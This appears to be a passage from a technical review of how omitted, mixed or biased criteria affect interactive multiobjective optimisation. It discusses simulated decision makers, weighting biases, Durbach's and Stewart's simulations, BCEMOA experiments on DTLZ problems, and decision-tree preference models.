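Talking to a model may also change what people value. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, each instructed to act as a thinking partner. The conversations temporarily shifted their value priorities towards personal concerns. An optimiser that collected comparisons straight after such a conversation could fit priorities that do not last.

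### Criteria shown whole or in parts

A repetitive list can also distort the weights that people give. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives, described by three to six attributes in total. People gave an objective more total weight when it was described in more detail, an effect called the splitting bias. The bias appeared with several weighting techniques, but was somewhat weaker when the weights came from judgments of whole options. Interactive optimisers rely on judgments of that kind, so the bias should affect them less, but still affect them.

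The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, studied a real decision about regulating a lake and river system. Nearly all the local residents showed the bias, even though the researchers tried to prevent it through instruction and training. Most of the university students avoided it, but some of them had treated the task as a calculation exercise, according to Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*

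*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers an explanation: people start by weighting all the attributes equally and then adjust too little. In a simple version of this model, a criterion shown as $k$ of the $n$ lines on a page receives the weight

$$\hat w = (1-\lambda)\frac{k}{n} + \lambda w,$$

where $w$ is the weight the person would give on full reflection and $\lambda$ is how far they move towards it. Suppose the manager's considered weights are 0.6 for nutrition and 0.4 for variety, and she moves halfway. If nutrition is one line of two, she gives it 0.55. If the page splits it into vegetables and salt, it takes up two lines of three, and its total weight is 0.63. The first is too low and the second too high.

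Merging criteria on the screen therefore fixes the rate of exchange between them, as in the hand-worked problem, and tends to reduce their combined weight. On the circular front, the error in weight loses under 1% of the best utility with either of the manager's weights, whereas leaving out variety would lose 17%. A program can avoid the effect of a merged display by showing the criteria separately and merging them only inside its model. If an analyst later splits a merged criterion on the screen, the combined weight of its parts may rise because of the new display, even if the person's priorities have not changed.

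The size and direction of the bias vary between people. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, criticised earlier studies for drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. In her own data, dividing an attribute lowered its weight for some people and raised it for others. She traces much of the problem to people choosing numbers that express only a rank order, which the weighting method treats as exact ratios. She also shows that asking people only to rank the attributes does not solve the problem, because weights calculated from ranks alone are biased when an attribute is divided, even if the person's answers are fully consistent.

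The weighting procedure also matters. Marttunen and colleagues examined 61 environmental and energy decisions, in most of which people had weighted broad groups of objectives first and then the objectives within each group. In 71% of the 103 sets of weights they compared, objectives in the smallest group had a higher average weight than those in the largest. People do not seem to give larger groups enough extra weight, so each objective in a large group gets a small share. However, the groups contained different objectives, so some of the difference may reflect real priorities.

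### Whether there is a true utility to omit from

If weights change with the display, it is hard to say which ones are the person's own. Marttunen and colleagues observe that when two methods disagree, nobody can know which result better reflects the person's true opinions. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein went further, arguing that people often have no settled preference and construct one while answering. In their best-known experiments, people chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a poor chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second bet. If people construct preferences this way, there may be no fixed utility function for a model to omit objectives from, or to measure utility loss against.

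Evidence from decision aids supports part of this objection. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, asked 336 people to make trade-offs between three attributes of apartments. The weights depended on whether the questions used the most or the least important attribute as the reference point. Sun and colleagues also describe a 1997 experiment by Buchanan and Corner on interactive methods for production scheduling. A fixed starting solution affected the final decision, but there was no such effect when people could explore the options freely. An optimiser can therefore help create the preferences it is meant to learn.

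People who run simulations can reply that they do not need anyone to have a fixed utility function in their head. For example, *The treatment of uncertainty in multicriteria decision making* (Durbach, 2003) compares the rankings from simplified models with those from an "idealised preference structure", and in one experiment removes criteria from the models. On this reply, the ideal structure represents the judgments the person is trying to reach by thinking the decision through, and makes no claim about psychology. Utility loss is then measured against those judgments.

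This gives utility loss a meaning, but a person may have more than one such goal, because different questions might lead them to different considered judgments. In the menu example, the manager valued one more main course at two nutrition points. Suppose she could have settled on any value from 1.5 to 3, depending on how she came to think about it. She would then have no single utility function, but menu C would still be better than menu A across the whole range, because it is better whenever one more main course is worth more than 1.4 points. Leaving out variety would therefore be a mistake by every standard she might adopt. If her range ran from 1 to 3, some of her possible standards would favour A and others C, and the loss from choosing A would depend on which standard the experimenter picked.

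## Simulated choices with missing and confounded criteria

A researcher who chooses a simulated decision maker's true utility function can remove a criterion from the model and see how the choices change. Stewart (1996) did this for decisions with a fixed list of options. He gave the simulated decision maker an additive utility over an ideal set of criteria and generated options that did not dominate one another. He then ranked them with an additive model that left out criteria, confounded them or relied on inconsistent answers.

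The model still came close to the ideal ranking, provided the faults were moderate and the analyst carefully modelled how the value of a further improvement depends on the level already reached. Stewart also warned that the questions can shift the reference point from which people judge gains and losses, and that this could be one of the most damaging faults.

Durbach extended this work to decisions with uncertain outcomes, in a master's thesis that Stewart supervised, and measured the cost of each fault.

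### How Durbach built the model and damaged it

Durbach's simulated decision maker ranks 15 alternatives on seven criteria. Outcomes are uncertain, so each alternative has a separate set of scores for each of 50 scenarios. In the baseline scenario, the seven scores of every alternative add up to the same total, so none dominates another. Durbach avoided dominated alternatives because any sensible method ranks them low, so including them would make every model look better than it is. The fixed total also gives the criteria an average correlation of −1/6, because an alternative that scores higher on one criterion must score lower on the others overall.

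Each criterion has an S-shaped utility. The decision maker regards scores below a reference level $\tau$ as losses and scores above it as gains. For a score $z$ between 0 and 1, the utility is

$$u(z)=\begin{cases}\lambda\,\dfrac{e^{\alpha z}-1}{e^{\alpha\tau}-1} & \text{if } z\le\tau\\[2ex] \lambda+(1-\lambda)\,\dfrac{1-e^{-\beta(z-\tau)}}{1-e^{-\beta(1-\tau)}} & \text{if } z>\tau\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ is the utility at the reference level, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how sharply the curve bends below and above it. With $\tau=\lambda=0.3$, $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=4$, raising a score from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 0.41 to its utility, but raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds only 0.08. A straight line would give both improvements the same value, 0.20.

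The overall utility $U$ combines the seven utilities $u_j$ and their weights $w_j$ by multiplication:

$$1+\kappa U=\prod_{j=1}^{7}\left(1+\kappa w_j u_j\right), \qquad \kappa=3.$$

Because $\kappa$ is positive, a good score on one criterion makes a good score on another worth more. An additive model ignores this interaction, but when this was its only fault, the additive model that used all 50 scenarios produced a ranking that correlated at 0.94 with the true one, where 1 would mean the same order.

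Durbach then left out none, one or two of the seven criteria. He assumed that people usually forget the less important ones, so he chose which to keep at random, with probabilities proportional to their rank in importance. If he drew them one at a time, a single omitted criterion would be the least important of the seven in 52% of runs and the most important in fewer than 2%.

To mix criteria, he replaced neighbouring pairs with two blends:

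$$z'_j=(1-\gamma)z_j+\gamma z_{j+1}, \qquad z'_{j+1}=\gamma z_j+(1-\gamma)z_{j+1}.$$

He set $\gamma$ to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. At 0.5, the two blends would be identical. *Machine Decision Makers as a Laboratory for Interactive EMO* builds on this research with its simulated people.

Durbach's model applies the person's own weights and curves to the blends. If the curves were straight lines and the weights of a pair were 0.8 and 0.2, then with $\gamma=0.3$ the model would rank alternatives as if the weights were 0.62 and 0.38. Durbach's model does not learn from answers, so it cannot undo such a blend by refitting its weights, as a model could in the hand-worked problem.

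For the same reason, his omissions cause no omitted-variable bias. The remaining criteria keep their correct relative weights, as if the person had forgotten the missing criterion when answering but judged the others accurately.

Durbach added two more faults by moving the reference levels by 0.1 and approximating each curve with one, two or four straight segments. He also varied how many scenarios the simpler models used, which made 162 combinations in all.

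### What omission and mixing cost

Averaged over all combinations, mild and severe, the additive model's correlation with the true ranking fell from 0.94 to 0.62. Under the worst conditions, the model placed the truly best alternative in its top two 34% of the time, compared with 92% under the best conditions. A random ranking would do so 13% of the time.

Durbach also recorded where the truly best alternative came in the model's ranking, and where the model's first choice came in the true ranking. Both ranks would average 8 if the model ranked at random.

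| Condition | Position of the true best in the model's ranking | True rank of the model's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| No faults | 1.44 | 1.47 |
| No criteria omitted, other faults varied | 2.18 | 2.41 |
| One omitted, other faults varied | 3.74 | 3.22 |
| Two omitted, other faults varied | 4.75 | 4.12 |
| No mixing, other faults varied | 3.33 | 3.07 |
| Mixing of 0.1, other faults varied | 3.46 | 3.14 |
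| Mixing of 0.3, other faults varied | 3.89 | 3.55 |

Omitting one criterion moved the true best down by 1.56 places, while all the other faults together moved it down by an average of 0.74. The true rank of the model's first choice worsened by only 0.81 places, compared with 0.94 for the other faults. If the best alternative owes its position to its score on the missing criterion, it falls a long way, but the one that replaces it may be nearly as good. The true rank of the first choice is therefore the better guide to utility loss, though still a rough one, because neighbouring alternatives can be almost equal in utility or far apart.

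Mixing worsened results only slightly at 0.1 and by about half a place at 0.3. Durbach calls omission and mixing the two most significant faults, but for mixing this depends on the measure. He used F-statistics, which compare the variation due to a fault with the random variation between runs. For the position of the true best option, the F-statistic was 8,820 for omission, 453 for mixing, and lower for the other two faults. For the true rank of the first choice, omission again had by far the largest F-statistic, but shifted reference levels and coarse curves both had larger F-statistics than mixing.

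Stewart's conclusion that moderate faults are tolerable therefore fits Durbach's results for slight mixing better than his results for omission. The chance that the true best alternative was among the model's top three fell from 85% to 65% with one criterion missing, and to 52% with two missing. An analyst who gives the decision maker a shortlist of three from such a model would often leave out the best alternative.

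Large errors in the weights can be just as harmful. In a separate experiment, Durbach added random errors to the weights. With seven criteria, the average weight is 0.14. Errors of up to 0.05 worsened the true rank of the model's first choice from 1.53 to 1.97, and errors of up to 0.10 worsened it to 2.90. Further questions can correct a weight only if its criterion is in the model. To find missing criteria, Durbach suggests asking how alternatives that score equally on every listed criterion might differ, and whether the difference matters.

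Two other simulations suggest that the loss of accuracy also depends on how an analyst asks for preferences. *Comparing the predictive validity of alternatively assessed multi-attribute preference models* (1996) left relevant attributes out of the questions and added errors to the answers. The elicitation procedure affected how well the resulting models predicted preferences.

*Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* deals with people who are given a list of attributes that does not match their own objectives. The simulated decision makers either weighted the attributes directly, or first modelled how the attributes affected each objective and then stated preferences over the objectives. The two-step method gave less error unless the problem had few attributes and objectives. For an optimiser with mixed criteria, this suggests modelling how the displayed criteria relate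 to the person's own objectives, although the person must know what those objectives are.

### Why the better models lost more

Durbach compared the additive model with simpler ones that used less of the information about the 50 scenarios. The simpler models performed worse to begin with, but their performance fell less when he added the faults. He considered whether they were more robust or already so inaccurate that the faults made little difference.

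A rough calculation supports the second explanation. Suppose a model's score for each alternative is the true utility plus independent noise, and let $n$ be the variance of the noise divided by the variance of true utility. The correlation between the model's scores and true utility is then

$$\rho=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+n}}.$$

For the full additive model, a correlation of 0.94 means $n$ is 0.13, and a correlation of 0.62 means $n$ is 1.60. The faults therefore added about 1.47 to $n$. Adding the same amount to $n$ for the other models gives the last column below.

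| Information the model uses | Correlation without faults | Correlation with faults | Prediction from equal added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 scenarios | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.62 (used to set the noise) |
| Mostly average scores | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| The 3, 5 or 10 most likely scenarios | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Mostly the single most likely scenario | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

The simpler models lost slightly more than expected from equal noise, so these figures are not evidence that they are more robust. The formula is only an approximation here, because Durbach reports averages of rank correlations. He still thinks the simpler models have some real robustness to omission. With two criteria missing, the model using the ten most likely scenarios ranked the true best option in its top three 51% of the time, almost as often as the full model.

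Mixing affected good and bad models more evenly than omission did. Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.3 moved the true best alternative down the ranking by 0.56 places in the full model and 0.50 in the model that used the most likely scenarios. Omitting two criteria moved it down by 2.57 and 0.43 places, respectively. This is probably because mixing makes the effective weights more equal. Every alternative has the same total score in the baseline, so more equal weights bring the alternatives' overall values closer together. In Durbach's simulation, a scenario raises or lowers all of an alternative's scores at once, and mixing does not shrink these swings. A model that uses only a few scenarios is then more likely to rank an alternative too high because those scenarios happened to favour it.

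A missing criterion can look unimportant in a test on a crude preference model, but the omission accounts for a larger share of the remaining error as the rest of the model improves.

### Curved values and shifting reference points

*Use of Piecewise Linear Value Functions in Interactive Multicriteria Decision Support* simulated interactive methods for choosing from a list. In line with Stewart's condition, it concluded that models need to represent changing marginal values, for example with value curves made of several straight segments. It also concluded that asking people for trade-offs they are indifferent between works much better than asking only which option they prefer. Methods with both features were highly robust to errors of judgment. Optimisers that rely on rankings and pairwise comparisons give up the advantage of indifference trade-offs to make the questions easier.

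In Durbach's experiment, approximating the utility curves with one straight segment instead of four worsened the true rank of the model's first choice from 2.99 to 3.55. Stewart had found that using a single segment did much more damage. Durbach attributes the difference to the shapes of the curves. His lay below a straight line at low scores and above it at high scores, so a line approximated them fairly well, but Stewart also simulated curves that lay on one side of the line. An analyst would therefore need to know something about the shape of the person's utility curve before deciding that a straight line was good enough.

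The two studies also differ on reference points. Shifting the reference level by 0.1 set Durbach's additive model back by only 0.26 places on one measure and 0.34 on the other, the smallest effect of the four faults he simulated. However, a model with a single straight segment doesn't use the reference level, so about a third of his runs could hardly show an effect. In the remaining runs, the average loss must have been roughly 0.4 and 0.5 places. He also tested only one size of shift, in one direction, with one family of curves. His results therefore don't rule out the greater sensitivity that Stewart warned about.

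An interactive optimiser could cause such shifts itself. Suppose the catering manager's current menus score 81 on nutrition, so 84 seems like a gain. The same 84 may seem like a loss after she has seen several rounds of menus that score about 90. If she then weights nutrition more heavily, the optimiser would combine answers she gave from different reference points.

*Goal programming and cognitive biases in decision-making* (Stewart, 2005) applied similar simulations to goal programming, in which people state a target for each objective and a program searches for the solution that comes closest. The simulations again used S-shaped values, with reference levels between 0.2 and 0.5. Two biases substantially worsened the results: anchoring, in which people start from an initial figure and adjust too little, and the avoidance of a sure loss. Asking for targets instead of comparisons therefore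 does not avoid unreliable answers. Listing every objective would not remove these biases either, because they affect the targets people set for each one.

### Removing the least important criteria first

Analysts sometimes deliberately leave out criteria to make a problem manageable. *Assessing the Impact of Criterion Significance on Ranking Stability* (2026) notes that statistical and machine-learning methods for reducing the number of criteria are becoming more important. The criteria with the smallest weights are the natural candidates for removal.

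In *Assessing the impact of criteria removal on Multi-Criteria Decision-Making stability*, Więckowski, Kołodziejczyk and Sałabun (2025) tested how removing criteria affects rankings in 900,000 random problems. Each problem had ten alternatives and between four and twelve criteria with random weights. They ranked the alternatives with four standard scoring methods, then removed the criterion with the smallest weight, shared its weight equally among the rest and ranked the alternatives again. They repeated this until the ranking changed or only two criteria were left.

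With four criteria, removing only the least important one changed the ranking in 76% to 80% of problems, depending on the method. With twelve criteria, removing the least important one changed the ranking in 32% to 37% of problems, and removing the three least important changed it in 85% to 88%.

These percentages overstate the harm in one respect, because swapping the eighth and ninth alternatives counts as a change even though it would not affect the choice. When the first removal changed the ranking, the average similarity between the old and new rankings was 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means identical. The researchers stopped each run at the first change, so these similarities do not show how much a ranking would change if more criteria were removed.

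Więckowski and colleagues also measure similarity against each method's own full ranking. They chose no true utility function, so their results show how stable the methods are, but not how often the methods lead to a worse decision. Durbach's results are more informative on that point.

The order of removal makes the results look better than they would if people forgot important criteria. Suppose an additive model has the correct utilities and relative weights for every criterion except one, which it omits. Let $w$ be the true weight of the missing criterion and $u$ its utility. If the model ranks alternative $b$ above alternative $a$, then $b$ is at least as good on everything in the model. Any true advantage of $a$ must come from the missing criterion:

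$$U(a)-U(b)\le w\,[u(a)-u(b)]\le w.$$

The utility loss cannot exceed the weight of the missing criterion, so its upper limit is lowest when the criterion with the smallest weight is removed. If the researchers generated the weights as uniform random numbers and rescaled them to sum to one, the smallest of twelve would average about 1% of the total and the largest about 15%. Removing the criterion with the smallest weight, which changed a third of the rankings, would then have removed only about 1% of the total weight.

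People do not forget their objectives in order of importance: 10% of the business students failed to list their own top objective. Durbach's random omissions are therefore more realistic than removing criteria in strict order, but if he drew the criteria one at a time, the chance of omitting the top one was still well below 10%. The students' rate may not apply to comparisons, but a simulation based on what people actually forget would probably show greater losses than either study did.

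### Why a fixed list limits the damage

Durbach and Więckowski and colleagues give the model a predefined list of alternatives. The model can rank them in the wrong order, but it cannot create new ones that score well because of its errors.

In Durbach's baseline scenario, every alternative divides the same total score among seven criteria. If the model omits one criterion, the alternative it ranks first still scores above zero on that criterion, because every alternative on the list received a random share, averaging a seventh of the total. A program that could design its own alternatives could keep raising the modelled utility by moving score from the missing criterion to those in the model, until the missing criterion had a score of zero.

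The loss would still be at most $w$, but a search could bring it much closer to that limit. With a fixed list, the loss can reach $w$ only if two alternatives have equal modelled utility and one has the best possible score on the missing criterion while the other has the worst. A random list of 15 is unlikely to contain such a pair. A search that produces thousands of solutions and keeps those with the highest modelled utility is much more likely to return one with a very low score on the missing criterion.

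A decision maker choosing from a fixed list may also be able to correct the model's mistake. If the model ranks the best alternative fourth of 15, the decision maker can still read that far and choose it. An evolutionary search, however, may discard the best solution in an early generation or never produce it.

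## Simulated decision makers in evolutionary search

Stewart and Durbach gave their simulated decision makers a fixed list of options. López-Ibáñez and Knowles built similar faults into a search that creates its own solutions, and found that omitting objectives did much more harm than mixing them. They tested the algorithm BCEMOA, and the effect of an omission depends on how that algorithm works.

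### How BCEMOA uses the answers

*Brain-Computer Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization (BC-EMO)* (Battiti and Passerini, 2009) builds its algorithm on NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm that sorts its population into layers. The top layer holds the solutions that no other solution dominates, the next holds those that only the top layer dominates, and so on.

BCEMOA ranks solutions first by layer, then by learned utility within each layer. A solution in the second layer therefore ranks below every solution in the first, however high its learned utility. This ranking determines which solutions survive and which become parents.

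To learn the function, the program breaks each ranking into pairs. For every pair in which the person prefers solution $z$ to solution $z'$, it looks for a function $U$ that satisfies

$$U(z)-U(z')\ge 1-\xi, \qquad \xi\ge 0,$$

where $\xi$ is the amount by which the function misses a margin of 1. Among all the candidate functions, it chooses the one that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum \xi,$$

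where $w$ contains the function's weights and $C$ is the penalty for missing the margin. A high $C$ makes the function follow the answers closely, and a low one makes it simpler and more tolerant of mistakes. Battiti and Passerini set $C$ to 100 because they assumed error-free answers.

The function can be linear or curved. The program chooses the type by cross-validation, which means hiding some of the answers, fitting the function to the rest and checking how well it predicts the hidden ones. If the predictions are perfect, the program stops asking questions.

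In the first tests, the decision maker was a program with a linear utility function that made no mistakes and considered every objective. Battiti and Passerini measured the error by comparing the final solution with the one the same algorithm found using the true utility. They used DTLZ problems, which are artificial test problems that can have any number of objectives. On DTLZ6, two rounds of at most 15 solutions brought the error below 1%, even with ten objectives. On DTLZ1, five solutions were enough for up to four objectives, but with eight or ten objectives the error was between 40% and 200%, depending on the number of questions. Learning from a few rankings can therefore produce large errors even when no objective is missing.

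### Where an omission enters

Omitting an objective can harm the search through the dominance test alone. In DTLZ1, lower values are better, and the objective values of any solution on the Pareto front add up to 0.5. Suppose there are three objectives and the person wants to minimise $0.5f_1 + 0.3f_2 + 0.2f_3$. The best solution has $f_1 = f_2 = 0$ and $f_3 = 0.5$.

| Objective omitted | Solution the search heads for $(f_1, f_2, f_3)$ | True cost |
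|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.10 |
| $f_1$ | (0.5, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| $f_2$ | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.15 |
| $f_3$ | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.10 |

If the program omits $f_1$, it can reduce the other two objectives to zero by moving the whole total to $f_1$. No solution can do better on the objectives the program measures, so the top layer contains only solutions of this kind. The learned function gives them all the same value, so the person's answers cannot change the outcome, which is the worst solution on the front. If the program omits $f_3$ instead, it moves towards the best solution by luck.

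The search may even return a solution that is not on the front. All the objectives in DTLZ1 share a factor that shrinks as solutions approach the front. Once $f_2$ and $f_3$ are zero, reducing this factor no longer improves them, so it can stay large and leave $f_1$ far above 0.5. Battiti and Passerini narrowed the range of the problem's variables to exclude solutions with values of zero, which made the learning task harder but also happens to prevent this extreme case.

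The omitted objective affects the model differently. The catering manager ranked the menus C, A, B because she cared about variety, but the program measures only cost and nutrition, on which B dominates C. BCEMOA can still fit her ranking because its function does not have to reward low cost or high nutrition. Battiti and Passerini could not easily impose that condition without making their method less flexible, so they relied on the dominance test to rule out solutions that are plainly worse.

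With a linear function and $C=100$, the minimisation above gives

$$U = 3.81\times\text{cost} - 0.62\times\text{nutrition}.$$

The model's scores for C (5.80 dollars, nutrition 88), A (4.40, 81) and B (5.60, 90) are −32.4, −33.4 and −34.4. These scores reproduce the manager's ranking, but the model gets there by giving higher scores for higher cost and lower nutrition. The search might then find menu E, which costs 4.90 dollars, has a nutrition score of 89 and, like A, has four main courses. The manager's true utility is 48 for E and 45 for A. Neither menu dominates the other, so they are in the same layer and the model's scores decide their order. The model gives E a score of −36.4, so the program ranks A above E.

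A fourth menu would reveal a problem if the program could fit only linear functions, because no linear function of cost and nutrition can rank the menus in her order: C, A, B, D. But the program can also fit a curved function that gives this ranking.

The program's stopping rule tests only whether the model matches the manager's answers. If she forgets variety when she answers, cross-validation may find no errors, and the program would then stop asking questions.

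### The 2015 experiments

López-Ibáñez and Knowles separated the machine decision maker, the method of asking questions and the evolutionary algorithm, so that researchers could change each one independently. They also listed the objectives in the true utility function separately from those that the algorithm optimises.

The simulated decision maker had a linear utility function of five or seven objectives, with three sets of random weights. The simulation omitted up to two objectives, choosing which to keep at random with probabilities proportional to their weights, so it usually kept the important ones. It blended the remaining objectives in pairs, with $\gamma$ set to 0, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. It also added random noise, with a standard deviation of up to 0.2, to the utilities used for the rankings.

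Because the decision maker held the omitted objectives constant when ranking solutions, an omission affected the dominance test, the model and the answers all at once. The experiments cannot show how much each contributed, but they do separate the effect of the wrong objectives from the difficulty of learning, by comparing three versions of the algorithm:

- The ideal version used the true utility function directly.
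- The informed version used the faulty utility function directly and searched on the faulty list of objectives, so it had nothing to learn.
- The learning version searched on the same faulty list and had to learn the faulty utility function from up to three rankings of ten solutions each.

Each version ran for 500 generations on four DTLZ problems, ten times for each set of weights. López-Ibáñez and Knowles rescaled true utility so that the worst final solution from any run scored 0 and the best scored 1.

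Omitting a single objective caused a significant loss in both the informed and the learning versions. With two omitted, the score on some problems was less than half of the ideal version's. The published charts run down to roughly the lowest average score, including its margin of error. With five objectives, these lower ends were:

| Problem | Omission only | Mixing only | Noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
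| DTLZ1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| DTLZ2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| DTLZ6 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| DTLZ7 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

These figures are only a rough guide because they include errors the learning version would have made without any faults. On DTLZ1 with seven objectives, the charts for all three faults go down to between 0.70 and 0.75. Battiti and Passerini had found this problem the hardest to learn with many objectives, so ordinary learning errors may account for much of the loss.

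The informed version is better evidence than the learning version that omission itself does harm, because it had a perfect copy of the faulty utility function and still performed poorly. On DTLZ7, the learning version did almost as well as the informed one, so learning was easy there, but both returned solutions far from the decision maker's true preference.

Mixing had no noticeable effect at $\gamma=0.1$. At $\gamma=0.2$, the effect depended on the problem. The learning version found a worse solution than the other two on DTLZ2, but mixing helped it on DTLZ7 with five objectives.

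The shape of these test problems may partly explain why the informed version tolerated mixing so well. In the three-objective example, a linear utility function puts everything on the objective with the lowest weight. Suppose the program blends each objective with the next at $\gamma=0.2$, and $f_3$ with $f_1$. If the decision maker applies the original weights to the blends, the effective weights change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.44, 0.34 and 0.22. $f_3$ still has the lowest weight, so the best solution does not move. The front of DTLZ2 is curved in a direction that also makes a linear utility function choose an extreme. On a front where the best solution is a compromise, the same change in the weights would move it a little and cause a small loss.

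Noise clearly hurt the informed version at its highest level but had a limited effect on the learning version. On DTLZ1 with five objectives, high noise even improved the learning version's results. The informed version probably suffered more because it used a noisy utility function throughout the search, whereas noise affected only the learning version's few rankings, after which it searched with a fixed function. When López-Ibáñez and Knowles combined strong noise with strong mixing, the learning version sometimes beat the informed one.

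A simpler model can smooth out random errors in the answers, but it cannot restore an objective that every answer ignores, so noise and omission need different responses. López-Ibáñez and Knowles called their experiments preliminary and had yet to fully analyse how the faults interact.

### Whether more questions help

In Battiti and Passerini's tests, a second round of questions often corrected a poor first model, especially when each round contained few solutions. A third round added little. The decision maker in those tests had no missing objectives, so these results show only that more questions can reduce ordinary learning errors.

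López-Ibáñez and Knowles did not vary the number of rounds, but their informed version shows roughly how the learning version would perform if it learned the faulty utility function perfectly. Without noise, more answers would bring the learning version closer to the informed one, which had already lost much of the true utility. On DTLZ7 the two versions already performed almost equally.

The gap between the two versions often shrank as more objectives were omitted. López-Ibáñez and Knowles explain that a function of fewer objectives is easier to learn, even though it is further from the true one. A designer who measured only how well the model predicted the answers would see an improvement while the final solution got worse.

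More questions can also entrench an error, depending on which solutions the program shows. Quadt and colleagues classify BCEMOA's choice of questions as greedy, because after the first round it shows the solutions that its current model ranks highest. They warn that asking only about top-ranked solutions can trap a search in a local optimum, a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. If the model gives too little weight to variety, the varied menus are unlikely to rank near the top, and the manager's later answers will provide little information about them.

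Active learning tries to avoid this by balancing questions about promising solutions with questions about those whose predicted values are uncertain. This helps when the model includes the relevant objective but gives it the wrong weight. If the model omits variety, it assigns the same value to two menus that differ only in variety, with no uncertainty about which is better, so the algorithm has no basis for selecting that comparison.

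### S-shaped preferences

The 2015 omission results came from linear utility functions, so the shape of the decision maker's preferences cannot explain them. But shape can also cause failures. *Realistic Utility Functions Prove Difficult for State-of-the-Art Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Algorithms* (Shavarani, López-Ibáñez and Knowles, 2021) tested two leading interactive algorithms on decision makers with S-shaped utilities, based on models from behavioural economics. Neither algorithm consistently found the most preferred solution, even though the problems had only two or three objectives.

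An S-shaped curve can mislead a search. Durbach's, for example, is steepest around its reference level of 0.3. Suppose a person wants to maximise two objectives, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, whose scores can add up to at most 0.6.

| Solution $(f_1, f_2)$ | Utility |
|---|---|
| (0.6, 0) | 0.451 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.300 |
| (0.25, 0.35) | 0.293 |
| (0, 0.6) | 0.369 |

This person would rather do well on one objective than reach the reference level on both. A search that starts at (0.2, 0.4) and makes small improvements ends at (0, 0.6), with a utility loss of 18%, even though every objective is present and correctly measured and the answers contain no errors. With a linear utility function, (0.6, 0) would be the only peak on this front.

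Such traps probably do not fully explain the 2021 results. BCEMOA, for example, spreads its population along the entire front before its first query to the decision maker, and with two objectives even five random solutions will usually include some from each side. With more objectives, the front has more extremes, and five or ten solutions cannot represent them all.

In *On Benchmarking Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Algorithms*, Shavarani, López-Ibáñez and Knowles (2024) extended their tests to problems with up to ten objectives and added simulated biases. *An Interactive Decision Tree-Based Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithm*, which introduced a rival method, concludes from research with machine decision makers that some leading algorithms are not robust to realistic preferences and biases.

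A better model or better questions could find the right peak of an S-shaped function, because the answers depend on the objectives the program measures. Neither could have recovered the objectives missing from the 2015 answers.

### Decision trees as a remedy

*An Interactive Decision Tree-Based Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithm* replaces the fitted utility function with a decision tree, which predicts a preference through a series of yes-or-no tests. To compare two menus, it might check whether the first is at least a dollar cheaper, and then whether it scores more than five points lower on nutrition. Once trained on the person's rankings, the tree can compare any two solutions quickly, and a person can read the reasons for each prediction. The algorithm uses these comparisons to select which solutions survive, which is intended to cancel out biases and estimation errors.

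Combining many comparisons can cancel errors that favour different solutions in different comparisons, but it may not cancel the error caused by an omitted objective. If the tree omits variety, every comparison between a cheap, repetitive menu and a more expensive, varied one can favour the repetitive menu.

S-shaped preferences are also a problem for the tree. Quadt and colleagues object that it learns from the differences between two solutions, and so assumes that a trade-off is worth the same at every level. Consider a person who weights two objectives equally and has Durbach's curve for each. Moving from (0.3, 0.9) to (0.5, 0.7) raises $f_1$ by 0.2 and lowers $f_2$ by 0.2. Before weighting, the gain in utility on $f_1$ is 0.41 and the loss on $f_2$ is 0.08, so the person accepts the move. Moving from (0.7, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.3) changes the objectives by the same amounts, but the gain is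 0.08 and the loss is 0.41, so the person refuses. A tree given only the differences must predict the same answer both times.

Quadt and colleagues propose an alternative that also uses a tree, but theirs divides the solutions themselves into regions and estimates how much the person likes each region. To score a possible dividing line, the program counts the person's comparisons in which the preferred solution lies above the line and the rejected one below, subtracts the number in which the reverse is true, and divides the absolute value of the result by the total number of comparisons. If eight of ten comparisons go one way, one goes the other way and one has both solutions on the same side, the score is 0.7. The program uses the line with the highest score and repeats the process within each part. This tree could put the middling solutions in the example above in a higher-rated region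 than the extreme ones.

In simulations, Quadt and colleagues' algorithm was better at finding the most preferred solution than the older tree method or an algorithm based on a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that is hard to interpret. The three performed similarly on problems with few objectives. The new algorithm's final populations were slightly worse on average because it narrows its search more cautiously. This makes it less likely to exclude the best solution, which is what matters if the person will choose only one.

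Quadt and colleagues also applied their method to the crash safety of car designs, where inspecting the tree showed which objectives drove the decision maker's preferences. Such inspection can reveal that an objective in the search is irrelevant, but it cannot identify an omitted one, because the tree can only divide solutions by the objectives it has. Detecting an omitted objective requires a list of other candidates to test. BCEMOA-HD, Shavarani and colleagues' extension of BCEMOA, looks for hidden objectives this way.

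### Whether simulated people are a fair test

Simulated decision makers are useful because experiments with people are hard to control. Shavarani and colleagues argued in 2021 that researchers struggle to isolate a single bias in a human decision maker, or to repeat an experiment with enough people enough times to be confident in the result. A machine decision maker can also answer the same questions from different algorithms without getting tired or remembering its earlier answers.

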